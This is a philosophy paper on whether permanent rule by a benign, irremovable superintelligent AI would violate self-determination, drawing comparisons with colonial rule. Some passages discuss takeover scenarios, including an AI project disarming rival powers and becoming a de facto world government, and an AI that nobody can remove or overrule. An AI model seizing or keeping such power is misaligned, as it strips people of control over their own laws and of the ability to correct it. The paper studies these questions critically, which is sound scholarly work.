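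Even a power that nobody can misuse may leave its holder with choices. If building a sea wall and moving inland would be equally good for the town, the AI can order either without doing anything wrong, and the residents depend on which it chooses. They may also disagree with the AI about what is good for them, as a woman might if she would rather risk a flood than leave her street. Sparrow quotes an earlier definition from Pettit, in which power is arbitrary unless something forces it to track people's interests "according to their own judgements". So a perfectly reliable AI dominates its subjects less than an ordinary despot would, but it stops dominating them entirely only if it has no discretion and cannot override their own view of their interests.

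### Inferior status

Kolodny thinks the real complaint is about standing below other people. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that everyone has a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny 2025) describes domination as an "unstable amalgam" of this concern and a concern about invasion, neither of which is self-determination. Lazar has a similar worry, but thinks the republican ideal conflates three values: individual liberty, relational equality and collective self-determination.

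In Kolodny's sense, a hierarchy can exist when one person has power or authority over another, has more power or authority than the other over third parties, or receives more regard than he merits. A slave ranks below his master, while a low-caste labourer may have no master but still ranks below every member of a higher caste. Kolodny also imagines a law that punishes assaults on white people more harshly than assaults on black people, although both punishments deter equally well. Black people are therefore as safe as white people, and white people gain no power from the law, but it still marks black people as inferior.

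Not every inequality of this kind is objectionable. A driving examiner has power over a learner, but this power lasts less than an hour, concerns only the test and gives the examiner no higher rank outside it. Kolodny calls such inequalities "tempered". Benign AI rule has none of these tempering features, since it covers most public matters, lasts for life and offers no way out. The inequality would therefore be very great, if an AI can be anyone's superior at all.

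Kolodny's view implies that an AI could not be our social superior. He holds that only natural individuals can stand above or below one another, and he regards ranking a person beneath a collective body such as a state as a kind of category mistake. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, apply this view to machines. They note that Kolodny approves of inherited laws because the dead have no continuing relations with the living and so can't be their superiors. By the same reasoning, an automated system that decided on bail or loans couldn't be a superior either. Müller (2023), in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, objects that when algorithms replace officials, the people who deploy the algorithms still have power over everyone else. She is right about most actual systems, but no person controls the AI in this scenario. All human beings are equally powerless over their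 laws, so none of them ranks above the rest in that respect.

This conclusion is less secure if the AI is a person. Kolodny's point about category mistakes concerns collective bodies, and a superintelligence might be a single individual that talks with the residents, remembers their children's names and enjoys their gratitude. It would not be a natural person, but it is hard to see why that should matter to someone who has to bow to it. Sparrow expects people to pander to such a ruler much as cats and dogs try to please their owners. The AI's subjects probably have a complaint about status as well if it is a person, but not if it is only a very capable machine. In that case, an objection to AI rule based on status alone would fail.

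Sparks and Jayaram notice that something may still seem to be missing when a machine passes a perfectly just sentence. They suggest that a prisoner can blame or resent a human judge, who may be affected by it, and that this mutual vulnerability may be part of living together as equals. A machine without a will cannot take part in it, though they allow that a highly advanced AI might. Their suggestion explains some of the unease about being ruled by a machine, but losing this vulnerability is different from losing authorship of the laws. A colonial governor may be ashamed when the people he governs reproach him, even though they don't make their own laws. If a town votes to have cameras issue its speeding tickets, drivers have no officer to blame, but the town still makes its own traffic policy.

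### Personal freedom

The AI in the scenario might leave people freer in private life than many democracies do. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the political theorist Isaiah Berlin (1969) defines "negative" liberty as the area within which a person can act without interference from others. He observes that a liberal-minded despot could leave this area very wide, while a democracy could make it narrow. Self-government may on the whole protect civil liberties better, but Berlin treats "Who governs me?" and "How far does government interfere with me?" as separate questions and finds "no necessary connexion" between self-government and individual liberty.

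A self-governing village might vote to ban dancing, close the cinema and fine anyone who misses church. An atheist who loves to dance would have more personal freedom under the benign AI. But the villagers make their own rules, which the AI's subjects do not. The atheist could reasonably prefer to live under the AI and still admit that its subjects lack the villagers' collective self-determination.

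Berlin would surely have accepted that an AI's laws can reduce people's political liberty, although he defined the loss of that liberty as interference by other *human beings*. He was contrasting deliberate interference with mere inability, such as blindness or lameness, and a court order from an AI is deliberate.

He also describes a "positive" liberty, the wish to be one's own master, which includes taking part in the process that controls one's life. He thinks this wish may be as deep as the wish to be left alone, and perhaps older. Positive liberty is closer to collective self-determination, but it belongs to an individual, so a citizen who loses every vote has little of it even though her people governs itself.

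Berlin's account also counts against two arguments that AI rule involves no loss. He insists that giving up one good for another, even for excellent reasons, does not increase the good given up, so people who traded self-government for wider personal freedom would not simply have become freer. He also calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what people would choose if they were different as what they actually choose, so the AI's laws would not be the people's own just because fully rational people would have chosen them.

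### Cases that separate the complaints

Suppose an AI guardian watches over a country whose people hold elections, pass laws and debate them publicly. The guardian could cancel any law or silence any citizen, and nobody could stop it. It has never done so and would not, however foolishly people voted. By Pettit's definition, it dominates them all, even if they have never heard of it. But the people still decide, because their votes determine the laws. This would not be true if the guardian were prepared to reverse bad choices.

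The guardian does not become a joint author of a law by allowing it. A landlord who could forbid a tenant to paint her kitchen yellow, but doesn't care what she does, has not helped to choose the colour. But the citizens would lose some of their authorship if they learned about the guardian and started to write laws that they hoped would please it, even if it still did nothing.

Conversely, a people can lose its self-determination without coming under anyone's domination. This would happen if a republic of fifty million absorbed an island of fifty thousand, abolished the island's parliament, and gave every islander the vote and the same rights as everyone else. The national legislature would then set the island's fishing limits and decide what its schools teach, usually against the wishes of most islanders. Like the Libyans in Stilz's imagined annexation, the islanders would have equal status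 but would no longer decide their own affairs as a people.

A republican may say that the mainland majority dominates the islanders, and in many real countries that would be true. But as Sparks and Jayaram explain, Pettit sets three conditions under which a state's power does not dominate its citizens: they have equal influence over the laws, they can contest decisions, and the laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept. Suppose the republic meets these conditions and its courts often side with the islanders when an official treats them unfairly. The islanders would then have no complaint of domination in Pettit's sense, but they could still say that the island's schools were for the island to run.

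The table compares these cases with a permissive AI ruler, which resembles Berlin's liberal despot, and with an AI ruler that cannot do wrong and is not a person.

| Case | Domination | Inferior status | Loss of personal freedom | Loss of authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian that never acts | Yes | No, unless it is a person to whom people defer | No | No |
| Island in a fair republic | No | No | No | Yes |
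| Permissive AI ruler | Yes | Only if the AI is a person | Little | Yes |
| AI ruler that cannot do wrong and is not a person | Only where it has discretion | No | Little | Yes |

If the AI is perfectly reliable and is not anyone's social superior, only the complaint about authorship still applies in full. Any remaining complaint about domination depends on the AI's discretion, which a further case removes. In that case, an empire writes a fair and liberal legal code for a conquered country, builds simple machines that enforce it exactly as written, and then dies out. The machines have no discretion and, on Sparks and Jayaram's view, no will with which to dominate anyone. Nobody is left to rank above the inhabitants, and the code lets them live much as they please. But they did not write the code and can't change it, so they can still complain that the laws they live under are not their own.

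Some philosophers would deny that this is a complaint about self-determination. Gadomski argues in *Migration and the Point of Self-Determination* that the right to self-determination is fundamentally a claim against hierarchy and domination between groups. He relies on Getachew's history of anti-colonial thought, in which African and Caribbean leaders wanted to end an unequal world order as well as run their own states. Once no group dominates another, he says, the right is "essentially dormant". On his view, the people governed by the machines would have no use for the right until some other group threatened them, and the same would be true of people under an AI that dominated nobody.

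Gadomski thinks his account is more workable than one based on collective authorship because it doesn't require a large and divided population to have a single will, and it identifies the "self" in self-determination as whoever is under pressure from a stronger group. It also guards against a familiar abuse. Woodrow Wilson, the American president who promoted self-determination after the First World War, opposed it for peoples he considered unfit, and powerful states have often granted some self-rule while keeping economic control. These are good reasons to pay attention to power when a group claims the right in international politics, but weaker reasons to dismiss authorship, which Gadomski himself says we need not give up as an ideal. The island example also counts against treating the right as only a claim against domination, unless he can point to a hierarchy that remains after the republic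 has given the islanders equal votes and effective courts.

Kolodny disagrees more fundamentally. He holds that the claims behind objections to social structures belong to individuals, not to collectives, and he doubts that being part of a self-governing polity is valuable in itself. He could therefore agree that people ruled by AI lose authorship even if they are neither dominated nor made inferior, but deny that this loss matters.

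## Whether the claim carries over from colonies to humankind

When Britain ruled Ghana, Ghanaians could object that Britain was deciding their affairs. It is less clear who could make this complaint if an AI governed the whole world. Humankind as a whole is the obvious candidate, but it has never governed itself. Otherwise, the complaint must come from existing peoples, such as the Estonians and the Japanese, each of which would lose its own government.

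### Whether humankind is a people

The members of a people cooperate in shared political institutions, and humankind has few of these. The United Nations cannot tax anyone, its General Assembly cannot pass laws, and its members are states. Several political theorists think humankind also lacks what a world democracy would need. Valentini sets out their case in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*. Robert Keohane finds no "sense of common destiny" among the world's inhabitants, and Miller and others find too little trust and too few shared principles. Valentini imagines a democratic world body for climate policy that votes for a polluter-pays rule, under which the United States must take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. She expects the United States would refuse, and she accepts that global democracy is not feasible now.

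In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) set a lower standard for a demos, a people considered as a democratic decision-maker. They think a suitable group counts as a demos if its members *could* organise themselves democratically and act together as a state does, whether or not they have done so. The citizens of a stable democracy meet this standard, but the inhabitants of Yugoslavia did not as their country slid into civil war.

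Such a group needs reasonably coherent preferences. Suppose a third of the world's people prefer that all countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions, then that only rich countries do, then that none do. Another third prefer cuts by rich countries only, then no cuts, then cuts by all. The rest prefer no cuts, then cuts by all, then cuts by rich countries only. A majority then prefers cuts by all to cuts by rich countries only, cuts by rich countries only to no cuts, and no cuts to cuts by all. Whichever of the three humankind chose, most people would prefer one of the others.

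If one of these groups grew to more than half the world's population, the circle would disappear, but the world would be as divided as before. List and Koenig-Archibugi therefore also require some cohesion. People should broadly agree on what the question is about, even if they disagree on the answer. For example, they might all see the options as points on one scale, from the strictest policy to the laxest, and like each option less the further it lies from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved that majority preferences then cannot form a circle, and that a compromise in the middle can win.

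List and Koenig-Archibugi cite the founding of the International Criminal Court as evidence that humankind could develop this capacity. When negotiations began in the 1990s, some states wanted a strong and independent court, some wanted a weak one or none, and others wanted one controlled by the UN Security Council. As far as one can reconstruct the states' second choices, their preferences formed the same kind of circle. A coalition of more than 800 organisations took part in the years of conferences that followed. In 1998, 120 states voted for a strong court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. List and Koenig-Archibugi credit this mainly to persuasion, since the court's supporters made little use of threats or rewards.

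The example suggests at most that humankind, which is not yet a people, could become able to decide some matters as one body. It uses governments' positions as a proxy for their citizens' views, and List and Koenig-Archibugi admit that this proxy is very imperfect. China, India, Russia and the United States have never joined the court, and founding one court is much easier than agreeing on taxes.

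Individuals may have an interest in being able to form a wider people, even if a people that does not yet exist cannot have a claim of its own. An AI that nobody could remove would prevent them from forming one. Similarly, a law against marriage would wrong single people even though there was no couple for it to wrong. AI rule would also give individuals a new reason to want a wider people, because they would all live under the same laws. Valentini discusses the principle that everyone whom a law coerces should have a say in making it. Colonial history offers a parallel in Nigeria, where Britain drew the borders and put the inhabitants under one administration, and they went on to demand self-government as Nigerians.

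### The claims of existing peoples

The objection can apply to existing peoples even if humankind is not yet one. Estonians, for example, elect a parliament, which would no longer decide their taxes or criminal law under benign AI rule. Maguire (2024), in *Self-Determination and the Value of Nationality*, argues that members of a nation have an intrinsically valuable relationship, which gives them a presumptive claim against interference in their collective affairs. One ground for this claim is their strong interest in doing certain things together without outsiders. Those who define a people by its institutions can reach a similar conclusion from the interest in joint decisions that Renzo describes. He adds that a colonised people loses the power to make treaties, and Estonia would lose it too.

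Assigning the claim to existing peoples also protects them from one another. Suppose only humankind had a claim, and a majority of the world's voters chose to hand every country over to an AI. Even if Estonians had voted overwhelmingly against it, they would have no complaint as a people. The imagined referendum on annexing Libya, in which French voters outnumbered Libyans, raises the same difficulty.

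But existing peoples have a weaker claim over matters that none of them ever decided alone. If an AI regulated only the atmosphere, Estonians would lose their part in negotiating climate treaties and their right to reject them, a much smaller loss than losing their parliament. For such matters, the objection has to rely more on individuals' interest in forming a wider people.

### What people have and what they could achieve

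A defender of benign AI rule can accept all this and still doubt that most people would lose much self-government. Billions of people live under governments they cannot vote out. Nobody governs the world as a whole, and its climate is a by-product of decisions that countries and companies make separately. An AI that replaced a dictator and cut emissions would hardly seem to take self-government away from anyone.

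This is true of the self-government people have now, but it leaves out what they could still achieve. In 1970 the Portuguese lived under a dictatorship. An irremovable AI ruler would have taken no self-government from them that year, but it would have stopped them governing themselves after the revolution of 1974. Valentini gives the example of a young lecturer who cannot become a professor today but might in time. If her university abolished promotion, she would lose nothing she already had, but she would have good reason to object. Valentini also points out that when slavery was a dominant practice, hardly anyone could have shown how a society would manage without it. Concluding that abolition was not worth pursuing would have helped keep slavery in place.

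Renzo holds that people under a local tyrant keep their claim against outsiders as long as they have an interest in deciding things together and the capacity to do so. How much they would lose in practice depends on their prospects of self-government. They would lose a great deal if a democratic movement were close to winning. But if a ruling family has crushed every opponent for three generations, self-government may be so remote that the people in its prisons would gladly give up the prospect. And if a dictator had an obedient AI police force that made revolt impossible, the people might lose nothing under a benign AI ruler.

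Even then, an AI that was able to remove the dictator could hand power to his subjects instead of ruling them permanently. Stilz suggests independence in stages for peoples whose ability to protect basic rights is in doubt. They would begin with some local government and gain more power if things went well, while an outside authority stood ready to step in if abuses occurred. An AI could oversee such a transition and then withdraw, as Mill thought a good guardian should. The suffering of people under autocracy therefore supports temporary AI rule, and it supports permanent rule only if they could never learn to govern themselves.

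The baseline objection is more persuasive at the global level, because nobody knows whether humankind could ever run a common government. Koenig-Archibugi's *The Universal Republic* examines whether a democratic world state is feasible and desirable. If it is not, AI rule would take away little more at that level than the existing system of treaties and the chance to improve it.

### Four differences from a coloniser

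Colonisers usually said that they would govern better than the colonised could. The United States, for example, promised the Philippines "an enlightened system of government" (quoted in Stilz). Such claims were often false, but the AI is assumed to govern better than its subjects could. They therefore cannot complain that it governs badly or overestimates its own competence.

But greater competence does not by itself give anyone a right to rule. If it did, a well-run state could rightfully annex any neighbour it would govern better. A defender of AI rule may answer that the gap between people and a superintelligence is more like the gap between a toddler and its parents. However, toddlers cannot manage their own lives at all, while many human societies govern themselves tolerably well, and the arrival of something more capable would not make them worse at it.

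Another difference is that AI rule might not benefit any foreign people. Renzo defines colonial domination as control by "another political community", and an AI is not one, so its rule would not be colonial on his definition. It would still violate his condition for authorship, because the decisions would not come from the people's own members. Making the AI a citizen of every country it ruled would not solve this, because a ruler whom nobody can overrule does not decide together with its fellow citizens.

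Without a ruling people, one important grievance disappears. Naoroji could ask why Britain was giving self-government to the Boers and refusing it to Indians. Under an AI that treated all countries alike, Indians and Britons would be equally unable to make their own laws, so those who see colonialism mainly as inequality between peoples would have much less to object to. But peoples would still lose authorship of their laws, and more of them would suffer this loss than under colonialism.

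Human beings would also have made the AI, whereas no colony made its coloniser. One might argue that people who obey an AI are obeying something of their own, as they do when they obey a constitution. This depends on whether the people who obey it are the people who made it. If Japan imposed its constitution on Ghana, that constitution would not be Ghana's own, even though human beings wrote it. The engineers who build an AI are a tiny fraction of humankind, and the residents of a coastal town on another continent will have had no part in their work.

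Finally, an AI could come to power without conquest, if ministries relied on it more and more over decades until nobody could take power back. Its subjects would then have no massacres or stolen land to remember, so they might accept it much more readily than the Irish accepted Britain. On Stilz's account, those who did not accept it would have a weaker claim to independence.

However, the AI's having come to power without wrongdoing would not make its laws the people's own. If people never agreed to AI rule, we can still ask, as Stilz does about colonies, whether something is wrong with the continuing relationship. If they did agree, their consent might change the answer.

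### Whether the makers would rule

If a few people choose the AI's values, they may be the real rulers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short analysis from a research organisation, describes how this could happen. The makers of the first AI with general human-level abilities would have to choose the written principles it should follow. The obvious arrangement would give their governing board the last word whenever those principles were unclear or needed changing. If the AI then led quickly enough to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The project would then be a world government in practice, and its board would by default control how the AI behaved.

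Forethought does not say this is bound to happen. Whether it does depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on whether the project needs outside help. But some people might want to concentrate power in this way. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that if countries become more likely to fail catastrophically at cooperating, there may be reason to prefer a path on which one actor gains a decisive advantage and can use it to stabilise the world.

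As long as the board can change the AI's instructions, the board rules through the AI. Forethought thinks that if a private company aligned the AI to its chief executive, the result would probably be autocracy. People outside the company would then have human rulers who stood above them and might profit from them. This would be much closer to colonial rule than benign AI rule is, especially if the AI's makers all came from one country.

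Under benign AI rule the makers have lost this control. Like the residents of the coastal town, they cannot reverse the decision to move it, so it would be misleading to say that they rule. Similarly, a mother who taught her daughter to be honest does not govern the city when the daughter becomes mayor.

The comparison fits less well the more precisely the makers specify what the AI should do. If they trained it to weigh people's safety against their attachment to a place, the decision to move the town was the AI's. But if they trained it to abandon every settlement less than two metres above the sea, the makers largely made the decision and the AI carried it out. Most training would fall between these extremes, and the makers and the AI would share the decision. The residents do not make the decision in any of these cases, so the objection from self-determination does not depend on whether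 the makers still count as rulers.

The residents' position would be better if they had helped choose the AI's values. Forethought favours a project run by several governments over one run by a company or a single state, but it prefers a coalition of democracies to a body that represents the whole world. One reason is that the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power. Another is that, in a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. Forethought also argues that widening control from one person to a hundred million adds far more moral diversity than widening it again to eight billion.

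The argument about diversity may be a good one for avoiding a narrow set of values, but it does not answer the objection from self-determination. A Nigerian whose values exactly match those of voters in the coalition would still have had no part in the decision. Even people who would welcome a strong leader presumably want one from their own country, not one that foreigners designed. If the coalition's AI governed Nigeria without asking Nigerians, it would repeat a familiar feature of colonial rule, however democratic the coalition was internally. Forethought's proposal reduces this problem by making the arrangement temporary and offering countries outside it large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. If those assurances held, the AI would not be governing those countries.

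Giving everyone a vote on the AI's values would be fairer, though it might not be enough if the AI or its makers had already shaped what people wanted. In the late nineteenth century, France coerced Africans in its colonies into converting to Christianity and adopting French customs, and granted full citizenship to those who did. Renzo argues that their votes did not express their own agency, because the colonisers had manipulated their values. Ordinary education also shapes what people value, so influence alone cannot make a vote worthless. The danger is greater when a ruler controls the education and then relies on the votes it produces.

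### The theories of colonial wrong applied to AI rule

On a purely instrumentalist account, colonial rule was wrong because it violated people's basic rights, so benign AI rule would wrong nobody. Buchanan's version is less permissive because it also forbids unjustly displacing a legitimate state. That condition had little bearing on the European empires, but an AI would displace some states that clearly meet his standard for protecting rights. According to Stilz, he also holds that a fully legitimate state must use democratic procedures where the institutions for them exist. Estonia, for example, has such institutions. But someone who cares only about results need not accept either requirement.

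Under the democratic account, the lack of a vote on the laws is an objection to benign AI rule, but the reasons philosophers give for the vote don't all apply equally. Stilz cites Charles Beitz, who says that citizens have an interest in public recognition of their equal status, but if no human has a vote, none ranks below another. Thomas Christiano, whom she also cites, wants justice to be visible as well as done, and an AI could publish its reasons. Jeremy Waldron's requirement is harder to meet. He thinks each person has a claim to be treated as a "particular intelligence" with a view of justice worth considering. The AI considers everyone's letters, but it never has to accept what they say.

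On the associative account, the answer depends on whether people affirm the institutions they live under. Stilz requires this affirmation to be free of fear and indoctrination, and a superintelligence might be able to produce approval so subtly that nobody could tell whether it was free. If people did freely value their common life under the AI, much of her objection to a reformed empire would not apply to it. But her later work also requires that people be able to revoke their ruler's authority, and an AI that could not be removed would fail this requirement however popular it was.

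The authorship account gives the strongest objection, because it depends on where decisions come from, not how people feel about them. But it still requires a people that makes its own decisions or could come to do so. The more remote that possibility is, the less authorship AI rule takes away.

| Account | What was wrong with colonial rule | Is benign AI rule wrong? | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
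| Instrumentalist | It violated basic rights | No, if only results count | On Buchanan's version, yes if the AI unjustly displaced a legitimate state or bypassed working democratic institutions |
| Democratic | Its subjects had no equal vote | Probably | People have a claim to a share in the decision, and not only to equal status with one another |
| Associative | Its subjects could not affirm their institutions | Often | Most people do not freely affirm life under the AI or, on Stilz's later view, they have no way to revoke its authority |
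| Authorship | Outsiders made or controlled the people's decisions | Yes | A people governs itself or could come to do so |

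## Whether self-government is worth having apart from its results

Under benign AI rule, people would no longer make their own laws. Someone who cares only about results will ask what people would be missing, since the AI's laws are at least as good as any they could have written. Defenders of the objection need to answer this at step 4, the claim that making one's own laws has value apart from the results.

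### Two worlds

Two worlds could have the same laws, wealth and private freedom. In one, peoples govern themselves and have arrived at excellent laws through good sense and some luck. In the other, an AI wrote the same laws and nobody can change them. In both, a coastal town is moving inland with the same payment for each house, but the townspeople chose the move in the first world and the AI chose it for them in the second. If the self-governed world is better, self-government has value apart from the laws, wealth and freedom it produces.

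A fair comparison has to hold more than these things equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two kinds of instrumental benefit commonly credited to democracy: better laws and better characters. Mill cared most about character. So the AI's subjects must be as alert and public-spirited as the voters in the other world, perhaps because they run choirs and lifeboats while the voters are in meetings. The two groups must also be equally happy.

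Self-respect is harder to hold equal in the comparison. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, blind deference to a superintelligence would undermine the social basis of self-respect, which depends on people seeing themselves as sources of valid claims. If this means people would feel worse about themselves, that is a bad result, and the comparison must assume an AI-governed world without it. If it means they would have less reason to respect themselves, the argument assumes that self-government matters in itself, which is the point in dispute.

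Many people will still prefer the self-governed world, but it is hard to know why, and they may not know themselves. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) finds a similar confusion in debates about who should choose the values of AI systems. Some critics of leaving the choice to experts fear that it would "exacerbate inequalities", which is a complaint about results. Others call it domination, which would be wrong whatever the results. Critics don't always make clear which complaint they are making.

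Risk is the most likely hidden influence on intuitions about benign AI rule. Bagg, in *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, defends democracy as the least dangerous political order, because it is the one that a particular class, group or individual is least likely to capture. A reader who has absorbed this lesson may still fear the AI after agreeing that it is safe, much as people hesitate to step onto a glass floor that they know will hold them.

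One way to remove the risk is to imagine that both worlds are in the past. Suppose a historian has the complete records of each. Both lasted a thousand years and came to the same painless end, and the AI never abused its power. The historian might think that the AI's subjects lived dangerously, because it could have abused its power. But she can set that aside and ask whether their lives lacked anything. If she thinks they did, because none of them ever decided anything for their country, fear for the future cannot explain her judgement.

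She might still be biased towards the arrangement she grew up with. To check for this, suppose that people who have always lived under the AI could take over its work by giving up two evenings a week to run the country, with a guarantee that the laws would stay just as good. If they would refuse, and voters in the self-governed world would refuse to hand their work to an AI, both groups may simply be attached to what they know. It isn't obvious whether the people living under the AI would accept.

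*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* expresses the opposite reaction. It states that "We don't want democracy", because people want a truly good form of government, whatever that turns out to be. On this view, the two worlds are equally good, and people prefer the self-governed one only because democracy has protected them from bad rulers for so long that they have come to love it for itself.

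This explanation may be correct, but it would work equally well against almost anything people value for its own sake. Friends were useful to our ancestors too, but that doesn't mean friendship is valuable only because it is useful. The two-worlds test therefore shows that people can still prefer self-government after obvious bad results are removed, but not that this preference is justified. To justify it, a defender of step 4 has to identify something good that the self-governed people have and the others lack.

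### A record of moral achievement

An epistocracy gives power to the people who are most likely to decide correctly. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) considers a version in which the ruler is an AI that gets more decisions right than humans would, whether they act alone or together. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to this version, so anyone who still thinks there is something wrong with it needs a different objection.

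The usual objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI. Most proposals for epistocracy give some citizens more power than others. Mill wanted extra votes for the educated, and later writers have suggested an exam. Critics worry that the advantaged would do better in the exam and use their extra power to help themselves. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* finds this worry weaker than it seems, partly because it relies on questionable empirical assumptions. The worry does not arise under an AI, because no group of citizens gains votes at the expense of another. Nor does AI rule imply that some citizens are fit to vote and others are not.

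Another common objection is that nobody can tell who the wise are. *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022) argues that political competence includes moral knowledge and the motivation to vote accordingly, and that an exam can identify only some of the relevant traits. Someone who knows the constitution by heart may not care about the poor. In practice, an AI's motives would be at least as hard to check, but the scenario assumes they are good. A democrat might also say that a crowd of ordinary voters is often wiser than a few experts, but even then, Donahue's AI is more likely to be right than the crowd.

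Donahue's Collective Moral Achievement Objection is that every form of epistocracy denies peoples an adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. It concerns what a people does collectively, since individuals could still be brave, generous and honest under AI rule.

In 1833 the British Parliament passed an Act that ended slavery in most of the empire. If an AI ruler had issued the same order on the same day, the freed people of Jamaica would have gained just as much, but the British could not have been proud of abolition as something their own country had done. Like most peoples, the British also had things to be ashamed of. Britain had been one of the largest slave-trading nations, and Parliament voted £20 million in compensation for the slave owners and none for the people they had enslaved.

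An achievement differs from most results because nobody else can deliver it. Someone who takes a taxi to the finishing line of a marathon has not run a marathon. Similarly, an AI can give a country just laws, but not the achievement of having made them. This would explain why the self-governed world is better than the AI-governed one even though their laws are the same.

On Donahue's argument, writing its own laws is valuable to a people only if it acts well. A people that votes for a cruel law is its author, but the law is a disgrace rather than an achievement. Hannon quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who called democracy a gamble that a people, "in acting autonomously, will learn how to act rightly". If the gamble fails, Donahue's argument gives no reason to be glad that the people wrote its own laws. The self-governed peoples in the two-worlds test have done well, so they have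 the achievement, but a real people that chooses self-government over AI rule gets only the opportunity for it.

One reply to Donahue's objection is that people could still achieve great things together outside politics. Under benign AI rule, volunteers could crew lifeboats, restore a wetland or look after the dying. If this were enough, the objection would be much weaker. One difficulty is that a superintelligence might do all these things better, making the volunteers' efforts unnecessary, though it could leave some of the work to them. A more serious difficulty is that these groups are not the people as a whole. A charity can buy the freedom of a hundred slaves, but only a country can abolish slavery within its borders. Ending an unjust war and setting up a fair pension system also require a country to act. If achievements of this kind matter, volunteer work cannot replace them.

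The other, more uncomfortable difficulty is that a people can take credit for ending an injustice only if there is one to end. Suppose an AI could free every slave in a country today, but expects the citizens to do so themselves in ten years. Waiting would be monstrous, because the slaves would lose ten years of their lives so that their masters' country could feel proud of itself. Similarly, a lifeguard who lets a swimmer struggle so that a novice can win a medal for the rescue does wrong even if the novice succeeds.

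Donahue can treat the loss as real without implying that other people should suffer to prevent it. The citizens lose an opportunity when the AI frees the slaves, but they had no right to keep people enslaved to preserve it. In many other cases, the loss can be avoided without leaving anyone to suffer, because not every moral achievement requires a victim. A country can act well, for example, in deciding how generously to treat its old people or how much wilderness to leave to its great-grandchildren. The objection is therefore strongest where people already govern themselves decently and the AI would improve their laws only slightly. It is weakest under a brutal government, where the most valuable achievement would be ending the injustice and the victims cannot wait for the citizens to do it.

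The argument also allows an AI to hold some power. If an AI let people govern themselves and stepped in only to prevent a catastrophe, they could still build up an impressive record, just as a climber on a safety rope has still climbed the rock. A generation that created a benign AI and handed power to it might even count this as its own moral achievement, perhaps the greatest in history, but its grandchildren could not, since they would only have inherited it.

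It remains unclear why a people's achievements should be good for the individuals in it. A woman who voted for a just law shares in the achievement, much as a clarinettist shares in a quartet's performance. But most of a country's record is the work of people now dead, and many living citizens will have voted the wrong way or not at all. Donahue could answer that such a record has value even if it improves no particular person's life. Someone who believes a thing can be good only by being good for somebody will not accept this.

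### Power as a tool

Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, rejects the search for an intrinsic value in self-government. He starts from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, in which a character declares that things should belong to those who are good for them. Arneson thinks this is the right principle for political power. People have a moral right to exercise power only to the extent that giving them that right has the best consequences overall. On this view, a modern citizen who claims an equal vote because she was born into a society is mistaken, just like a nobleman who claims power because of his birth.

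Arneson's view is less harsh than it sounds, since he supports democracy and thinks it usually has the best results. His test also leaves open what counts as a good result. One could judge a regime by how happy people are, how well it protects their rights, or how far people treat one another as equals.

Arneson's later article *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019) illustrates the view with five strangers stuck on a steep mountain who must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced mountaineers and two are beginners. The beginners demand an equal say because the decisions affect everyone equally. The mountaineers refuse and, being stronger, make them accept this. Arneson sides with the mountaineers, arguing that nobody has a right to take part in decisions when their participation makes the decisions worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm.

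Arneson still finds no right to a say when he makes the slope gentler and the snow soft, so that the worst at stake is broken bones or an extra night in the cold. This version addresses the worry that the danger might be hiding a weak right. People might also tolerate being ordered about only in a short emergency, so he makes the mountain so tall that the five will spend the rest of their lives coming down it. He denies that this strengthens the beginners' case.

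The last change is the least convincing. People who spend twenty years on a mountain learn to climb, and the mountaineers would by then have poor grounds for excluding them. Over a lifetime the party would also have to settle questions that mountaineering experience can't answer, such as whether to spend the summer in a valley or press on, and how to share the food. Here the beginners' claim to a say looks much stronger than it did on the icy slope. If one assumes that the mountaineers know best about everything, including what would make the beginners' lives go well, the example becomes benign AI rule on a small scale, and readers will disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about AI rule.

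The mountain example is also better evidence against a right to self-government than against its value. The beginners may have no right to a vote that would endanger the others, but it could still be a pity that they spend their lives following orders. Step 4 requires only that something of value is missing. Arneson says the stakes of political decisions are so high that better results would outweigh any small consideration against imposed hierarchy, but this allows that there may be such a consideration.

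In another of Arneson's examples, a boat full of refugees sinks near a beach. Only a few of the sunbathers have lifeguard training, and they can save everyone if the rest follow their instructions. Arneson thinks the others have a duty to obey, because they have a duty to help and obeying is the only effective way to do so. Similarly, he argues that if a society could have a functioning government only by giving up democracy, its members would have a duty to cooperate with undemocratic rule, though he calls this a "big if". The condition does not hold in a country like Estonia, which already has a functioning democracy. If the sunbathers could organise the rescue themselves and save everyone just as quickly, the duty to help would give them no reason to obey the lifeguards.

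Defenders of AI rule cannot simply adopt Arneson's view, because he denies that competence gives anyone a right to rule. He considers an argument that if a small group knows the important political truths much better than everyone else and is not selfish or corrupt, only its members have a claim to rule. Arneson objects that rule by experts might make people's lives worse even if it produced better laws. The right to vote might make people more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate, and these benefits could outweigh the harm from somewhat worse laws. He adds that the question is hard to settle because it requires comparing what democracy does for people with what other regimes would have done for the same people.

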